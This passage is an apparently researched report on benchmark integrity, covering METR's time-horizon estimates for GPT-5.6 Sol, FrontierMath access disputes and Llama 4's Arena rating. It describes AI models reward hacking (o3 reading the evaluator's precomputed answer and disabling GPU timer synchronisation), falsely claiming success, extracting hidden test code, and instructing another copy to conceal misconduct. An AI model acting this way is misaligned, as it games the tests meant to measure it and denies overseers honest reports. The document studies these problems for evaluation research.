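These detectors are judged against human reviewers, who don't always agree. Sediqin and colleagues tested human agreement on a related question, whether an agent had falsely claimed success. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewers agreed on 48 of 50 final messages about whether the agent was claiming to have succeeded. They also rated how serious confirmed false claims were. The model judge's ratings matched their consensus with an F1 score of 0.97, where F1 combines misses and false alarms and 1 is perfect.

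Agreement figures need care when almost every case falls into one class. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewers agreed on the seriousness of 36 of 40 false claims, or 90%. But 38 of the 40 were serious, so reviewers who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would already agree about 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

(0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.29

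The kappa of 0.29, which would normally suggest poor agreement, is low mostly because there were so few minor claims. An alternative version of kappa that corrects for this gives 0.80.

Some disagreements are about what should count as cheating. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a Terminal-Bench task on path tracing, a method for producing realistic images. The agent searched for similar problems and found a well-known small program on its author's website that was related to the task but was not its solution. Programmers look up related code all the time, and Poolside did not think it could dismiss the search as cheating. Adding reviewers won't resolve such a case unless the benchmark's rules say what agents may look up.

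The UK's AI Security Institute has people review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected the results. It can't be certain, because reviewers can't know how many cases they missed.

### Planting shortcuts in the test itself

If researchers build the shortcut themselves, software can record whether a model takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with text-based games such as Wordle. They gave models access to files that included a hidden solution or code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, the files also let a model read or change its opponent's instructions. The software counted a hack whenever a model opened the solution or exploited one of the other weaknesses, so no one had to interpret a transcript.

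The average hack rate across 12 models was 17.2%. Each trial consisted of three games, and one hack was enough for the trial to count. The rates varied greatly by type of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of trials and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. Finding that a model avoids one kind of shortcut is therefore weak evidence that it avoids another.

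In separate experiments with five models, hacking generally became more common as the games became harder. This complicates comparisons between benchmarks, because a model that rarely cheats on easy tasks may cheat more on the difficult ones that attract attention. Forbidding hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

The method measures misuse of known weaknesses very reliably, but it counts opening the solution as a hack even if the model would have won without it. The hack rate therefore isn't the share of undeserved wins, so Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won when it didn't hack. The software records only the shortcuts that the researchers planted, so a model that finds a different one appears not to have hacked.

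## METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating counted three ways

After reviewers find cheating in transcripts, someone has to decide how to score those runs. In Anthropic's BrowseComp evaluation, this choice changed the score by less than one percentage point. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it moved the estimate of what the model could do from tasks that take a person about 11 hours to tasks that take more than 270 hours.

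### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmark scores are percentages, which are hard to relate to real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed using human working time instead. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain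 success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of the task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. For example, a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6 succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

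A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

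### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The suite it used for GPT-5.6 Sol, introduced in January (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Cotra's example is Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

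In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve than METR's to results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats each human time as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. For GPT-5.6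 Sol, though, how cheating was counted affected the estimate far more than any of these corrections.

### The three estimates

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests used to grade its final answer. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with ReAct, one of the harnesses it uses.

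| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | — |

At 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours is less than a day and a half of work, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's ability.

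An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, passes three by cheating and fails four. The last column uses the formula above, with β still at 0.6.

| Cheating counted as | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 6 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 7, or 43% | 11 hours |
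| Success | 6 of 10, or 60% | 26 hours |

The success rate doubles between the first row and the last, but the horizon more than quadruples. A flatter curve would increase the horizon even more. If β were 0.3, the first and last horizons would be about 2 and 41 hours, a factor of 18. In a real analysis, METR estimates β from the same runs, and counting cheating on the longest tasks as success makes the curve flatter. The 50% point can then lie far beyond the longest task in the suite, where METR has no data.

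### What each rule measures

If METR counts cheating as failure, the horizon measures how well the model did the work within the rules. This helps a company decide whether to give the model a day's programming, because the company can't use a solution that passes the tests without doing the task. But the figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task without cheating. One model copied answers to some SWE-bench Pro tasks from GitHub, and it still solved about two thirds of those tasks when it had no access to GitHub. If that share applied to the invented example, two of the three cheated runs would have succeeded honestly. The success rate would then be 50% and the horizon 16 hours, compared with 6 hours under the standard rule.

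The standard rule therefore combines ability and conduct in one number. If the developer trained the next version to stop cheating but didn't otherwise improve it, its measured horizon would rise from 6 to 16 hours. On a chart of horizons over time, this would look like a large gain in ability.

Leaving out the cheated runs assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as it did on the others, which was 43% of the time in the example. That might be reasonable if models cheated at random, but Roth and colleagues found that hacking generally became more common as their games became harder. If the same is true of software tasks, this rule mostly removes runs on difficult tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The curve then depended more on shorter tasks, which give little information about where the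 model starts to fail, and so the interval became much wider.

Counting cheating as success measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program. Some of the exploits take real skill, and someone evaluating hacking ability might want to know about them. But a model that extracts the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of software work. The comparison with people is also invalid, because the human times come from doing the task. METR paid its human testers more for better scores, but by mid-2025 it knew of only one who had cheated the way models do. A few had failed to start their clocks on time.

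Rerunning the test with the loopholes closed, as was done with IQuest-Coder-V1 and SWE-bench Pro, would be better than any of these rules. This would be harder for METR's suite because each task has its own environment and may have its own weaknesses.

All three rules also depend on detecting the cheating, since a run with undetected cheating counts as a success even under the standard rule. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, since that model might only have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. If a later model successfully hid its cheating, its measured horizon would be too high, and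 the interval around it would not reflect the error.

### Cheating in METR's earlier tests

METR had been removing such runs from its results for more than a year. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described several cases, mostly from OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. Its program searched the running test's memory for the answer the evaluator had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. Kernels from Sakana's search had a similar effect, perhaps by accident, but o3 described the shortcut in its code.

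The rate varied greatly between METR's two main collections of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggested that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may have led the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR used different harnesses for the two sets. A single cheating rate for a model can therefore mislead unless the tasks and set-up are reported with it.

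METR also tested whether instructions would reduce cheating. On one RE-Bench task, it added a sentence telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and METR acknowledged that o3 might have seen that the situation was contrived. Kouremetis and Roth and colleagues later found that rules reduced cheating by other models but did not eliminate it.

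The instructions had little effect, even though o3 seemed to understand what METR wanted. After o3 produced the plan for the fast kernel, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating did match the user's intention. Better instructions might help in those cases, and METR still lists the wording of tasks and harness prompts among the likely influences on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate.

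Cheating was at first too rare to change a horizon much. It occurred in 2.3% of runs in METR's tests of GPT-5. By April 2026, when METR published its measurement of GPT-5.4, the way cheating was counted visibly affected the result. According to an AI-generated news item credited to Smith, GPT-5.4 had a horizon of about 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. The item wrongly describes the horizon as the time a model can work on its own, so its figures may also be wrong.

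The higher figure is a little over twice the lower one for GPT-5.4, and at least 24 times the lower one for GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, their 50% point moves towards the few long tasks at the top of the suite, where a handful of disputed runs can shift the whole curve. The larger ratio therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated ten times as often as GPT-5.4.

### How METR judged the model without a horizon

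Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It did not expect the model to enable fully automated AI research and development, or to meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities.

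The earlier trend counts against the largest estimate, 270 hours. Cotra reports that the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. Horizons would have had to double roughly every five weeks to reach 270 hours seven months later. From 2019 through 2025, they doubled a little less than twice a year.

But this check is much weaker than the memory limit that ruled out Sakana's largest speed-ups, because progress can accelerate. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March considered this much too low.

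Cheating could have distorted the benchmark scores from OpenAI, as it did METR's own results. On another benchmark, Sediqin and colleagues had found that nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes were gamed. But cheating would make the model look stronger than it was. If even inflated scores did not put it far ahead of its rivals, METR's conclusion is safer than if METR had used the scores to argue that the model was exceptional.

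METR had the opposite problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that month. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its ability, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested before. It did misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. These observations helped METR judge that the model probably could not reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks on its own.

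In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also drew on its Frontier Risk Report from earlier in the year, for which it had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks later. METR (2026) wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests reasoning about conceptual arguments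 that people have rated. In its own report, Anthropic judged that the model was far from able to replace its researchers and engineers. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, and it described the outside testing as consistent with this.

A speedrun has no maximum score, so it can still distinguish between models that pass nearly everything in a fixed suite. In November, METR (2026) relied mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and information from Anthropic when it called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. One task is a narrow basis for that conclusion. Speed measurements can also be gamed, as o3's kernel showed, so the reliability of the result depends on how well METR inspected the winning programs.

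### The update of November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newer tests of public models and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

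This gives another reason to doubt the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model had a horizon of 270 hours in June, it could have done tasks nearly seven times as long as those that newer models finished in November. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours in late June fits better. Doubling every 3.6 months, that horizon would reach about 29 hours by 20 November, and the wide interval around the June figure easily allows for 40 hours. The suites differ, so the comparison is rough.

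The update also covers work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. METR still rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

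OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data. Its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. People disagree about the reason. Cheating on the checkable tasks could explain some of the difference, but real work also requires knowledge of a project and judgment about what matters, and METR designed its original tasks to require little of either.

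Using human graders removes the scoring program that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, but a model could still game the evaluation. METR warned in 2025 that training could lead a model to convince a judge that its answer was good instead of doing what the user wanted. Human grading is also slow. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

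### How independent the evaluations are

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asks the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

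The horizon estimates come from METR's own runs, and the report shows how much they change depending on how cheating is counted. But outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement, because METR keeps many of its tasks private to stop models from learning them. The judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models is harder to check because it depended partly on scores OpenAI supplied.

Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of the Opus 5.5 and Mythos evaluations from September onwards, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic had more control over a more detailed study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw much more internal information for this study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose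 which of them depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help its competitors.

METR accepts no payment for these evaluations. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free, which it also needs for its other research, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has evaluated some models, including several from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement, but it could evaluate them only after their release and without the kind of private information it used to judge GPT-5.6 Sol.

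## FrontierMath and who could see the questions

A private test guards against memorised answers only if the model's developer can't see it. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, consists almost entirely of unpublished problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

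### Hard problems that a program can grade

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. By mid-2025 it had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are research-level. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Epoch has published only 12 of the 350.

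Experts need a long time to grade a proof, so every FrontierMath problem has a single definite answer. A contributor to Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the answer had to be an exact number of about 20 digits or more, even when the question was abstract. The model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. Blind guessing earns almost nothing, unlike on a multiple-choice test.

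### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

When OpenAI presented o3, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2% on FrontierMath, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's involvement in the benchmark became public the same day, 20 December, when Epoch thanked the company in a new version of its paper. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and had asked for it before the launch in November, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch later admitted it should have been more open.

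Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the details in January. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this arrangement. Because the held-out set wasn't ready, Epoch could not check the o3 score independently.

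OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published the results of its own test on 18 April. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored higher, at 15% to 19%.

OpenAI's December results had already included a lower score that matched the 10%, according to a press report carried by BusinessGhana, but the headlines used the 25%. The report also quotes Mark Chen of OpenAI, who had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing time on each problem.

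### Possible explanations for the gap

*Computing time* is the explanation with the most direct support, because the gap between OpenAI's two December scores was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. The December model also scored higher with more computing on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles run by ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computing and would have cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the smaller one.

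Later experiments suggest that extra computing helps on FrontierMath too, though perhaps not enough to close the gap. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual limit on how much text it could read and write, and 29% with a limit ten times as high. Across 32 runs, it solved 46% of the problems at least once, but in a real test it would have to choose one answer without knowing which was right.

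*The harness* is hard to separate from computing time. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's run and suggested that the company might have used a more powerful harness. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% with tools, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, while Epoch measured 11%. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that the higher scores might come from some combination of extreme amounts of computing, tools, the harness and majority voting among answers. Epoch was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. Glazer had seen the transcripts of the high-scoring o3-mini run, which were extremely long and showed the model catching many of its own errors.

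*A different model version* also contributed. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was not the model it had shown in December. The released model had less computing time available, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the changes made it cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one, compared with 76% for the December model at its cheaper setting. These scores are not fully comparable, because OpenAI had trained the December model on part of ARC-AGI's public data.

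*A different set of problems* can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Suppose that the larger set contained the smaller one, and that the released model solved the same 45 problems but none of the 110 new ones. It would still have scored

45 / 290 ≈ 15.5%

The same calculation for o3-mini gives about 20%, well above the 11% that Epoch measured.

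The funding mattered because it raised the possibility of *contamination*, meaning that OpenAI's models had been trained on the problems. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this. According to a forum post by a user called bruce, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". OpenAI also had little time to use the data, since Epoch had begun collecting problems only around September 2024.

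Memorised answers would not explain well why OpenAI's own two scores differ, because a model that had learned solutions in training should have been able to recall them even with little computing. Contamination could still have raised both scores, or developers who knew the answers could have chosen settings that happened to suit these problems. The held-out set was meant to test for such an advantage, but it came too late for the December model, which OpenAI never released.

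So the gap probably came mostly from computing time, the harness and changes to the model. The 25% is therefore a real measurement of an expensive experimental set-up, but a misleading guide to the o3 that customers received.

### Results on the held-out problems

Epoch has since published separate results for the held-out problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems. This gives better protection than withholding only the solutions, because a company that has a question can still pay a mathematician to solve it.

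Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on both groups.

| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If access helped the model, the first score in each row should be higher than the second. It is higher in Tiers 1 to 3 but much lower in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. If access caused the whole difference in Tiers 1 to 3, the model's overall score there would have been about 42% without it, instead of 50%.

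These groups are too small to rule out a moderate advantage. For Tiers 1 to 3, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 25 percentage points. The held-out problems may also differ in difficulty from the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems in two runs and that five of them were among the 20 held-out ones, so the held-out problems in that tier may be easier. A reviewer could test this by giving both groups of problems to a model from another company. If that model showed the same difference, the cause would be difficulty rather than access.

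### How a secret test can still mislead

A developer can also receive questions through the test itself, because Epoch has to send the problems to the developer's computers if the model runs there. For DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, Epoch used another hosting company to keep the data secure. For a system called AI co-mathematician, Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers agreed not to look at them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports 23 correct answers out of 48 on Tier 4. The system had no limit on computing, so its score isn't directly comparable with those from Epoch's usual harness.

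Even if nobody reads the questions, repeated testing leaks information through the scores, as in the kernel searches that Gallego studied. In an invented example, a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 50 secret problems, and each version can really solve 25% of them. Chance typically moves a score by about six percentage points. The best of the 20 versions would score about 36% on average, and the developer might publish that score without seeing any of the problems. With 290 problems, the best version would score about 30%.

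Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of its problems had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month, Epoch released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

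Most of these errors probably lowered scores by marking correct answers wrong. In one of the few public problems, Epoch had misstated the question, and several models had correctly answered it as written. Outsiders can report such mistakes when a test is public, as they did with SWE-bench. A model that solves the problems itself will rarely reproduce a wrong answer from the key, so one that matches many of the key's errors has probably seen it.

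### Right answers without the reasoning

A model can also get a FrontierMath problem right without doing all the mathematics the problem was meant to require. It can make an informed guess and skip part of the intended reasoning, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing". Fourteen mathematicians looked for this in 29 transcripts of o3-mini, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. In one case, the model found a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove the conjecture.

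For example, suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first ten billion odd numbers. A model might calculate 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, extend the pattern of squares, and answer with the square of ten billion. It would be right without having proved anything. Extending a pattern can also fail. If you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. Continuing to double gives 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31.

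The mathematicians found cheesing in a substantial minority of the 13 correct solutions, but more often the model had solved the problem as intended. They judged that it drew on relevant theorems reasonably well in about two thirds of the transcripts, even when the author had hidden which techniques the problem needed. This is some evidence that the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. However, OpenAI supplied the transcripts, Epoch did not have all of them, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. About three quarters of the transcripts contained invented or misremembered material, such as wrong formulas.

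How much cheesing matters depends on what the score is supposed to show. Someone who just needs a number may not mind how the model found it, as long as the model is usually right. But *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that problems with a numerical answer usually require quite different skills from problems that ask for a proof. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can write proofs, which are most of what research mathematicians publish.

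A model can also find a shortcut in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. Epoch allows models to look up papers, so this was not cheating, but the problem required less original work than its author intended.

### GPQA questions in a model's training data

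The questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, are public, so a developer can train on them by accident or on purpose. Outsiders can look for the questions if they can see the training data. In July 2026, Elie Bakouch found lightly rephrased GPQA Diamond questions in training data that one model's developers had released.

Filters can miss reworded questions, just as they can miss reworded SWE-bench fixes, and a model trained on one may still recognise the original. Finding benchmark questions in the training data doesn't show how much they raised the model's score, since it might have answered some of them correctly anyway. To measure that, someone could retrain the model without the questions or test it on new ones of similar difficulty.

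Nobody outside OpenAI could make the same check for o3, because OpenAI had not released the model's training data and most of the FrontierMath problems were secret. Outsiders are more likely to find contamination when a developer publishes its training data, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a model with secret data is less contaminated.

Epoch AI has also tried to prevent leaks by using problems whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in the proof-checking language Lean, so it can't succeed by guessing a number. According to Epoch AI, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by the end of October, all after the training cutoff of every model tested. For another set of unsolved problems, Epoch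 AI commits in *FrontierMath* to giving developers equal access to the programs that check solutions.

### Scores in 2026

The best score on FrontierMath had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd had expected 32% by the end of the year. Part of the increase comes from corrections to the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the second, corrected version.

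On Tier 4, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. With so few problems, small changes in a test can move a score noticeably. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34) within about a day. OpenAI's page now shows 87.8% again. The company said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run, and it says on the page that each score is the highest at any level of effort.

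The best evidence on the old dispute comes from Anthropic, which never had OpenAI's access. In June 2026, its Fable 5 led Epoch's own rankings with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, so a model can do very well on FrontierMath without its developer having the solutions. By October 2025, the publicly available GPT-5 had also passed OpenAI's December 2024 score of 25%, scoring 29% in a single run of Epoch's harness. OpenAI's result was therefore an early sign of an ability that soon became common, even though nobody outside the company could check it at the time.

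## Llama 4 and the votes of Chatbot Arena users

FrontierMath's problems need to be secret because a model could memorise the right answers, but Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Instead, visitors to this public website evaluate AI models by comparing answers from two of them and voting for the one they prefer. The site opened in May 2023 and had collected more than three million votes two years later, according to its operators, who then called themselves LMArena. They were originally called LMSYS and are now called Arena.

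In April 2025, Meta advertised its new model Llama 4 Maverick with a high rating from Chatbot Arena. The rating was for a version that Meta had not released.

### How votes become ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's voters, describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can ask further questions before choosing A or B, declaring a tie, or rejecting both answers. The site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the vote.

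A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 20 points means an expected win rate of 53%, 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%. The site's software computes the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rate two models against each other even if users have never compared them directly. For example, if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points above C's, and A should beat C 76% of the time.

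### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Meta said "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed the rating applied to the model they could download, then noticed that that model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. Meta explained that it had been experimenting, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

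LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promising to test the released version. Its statement, quoted by Willison (2025), said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". By 11 April, the released version ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that this was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

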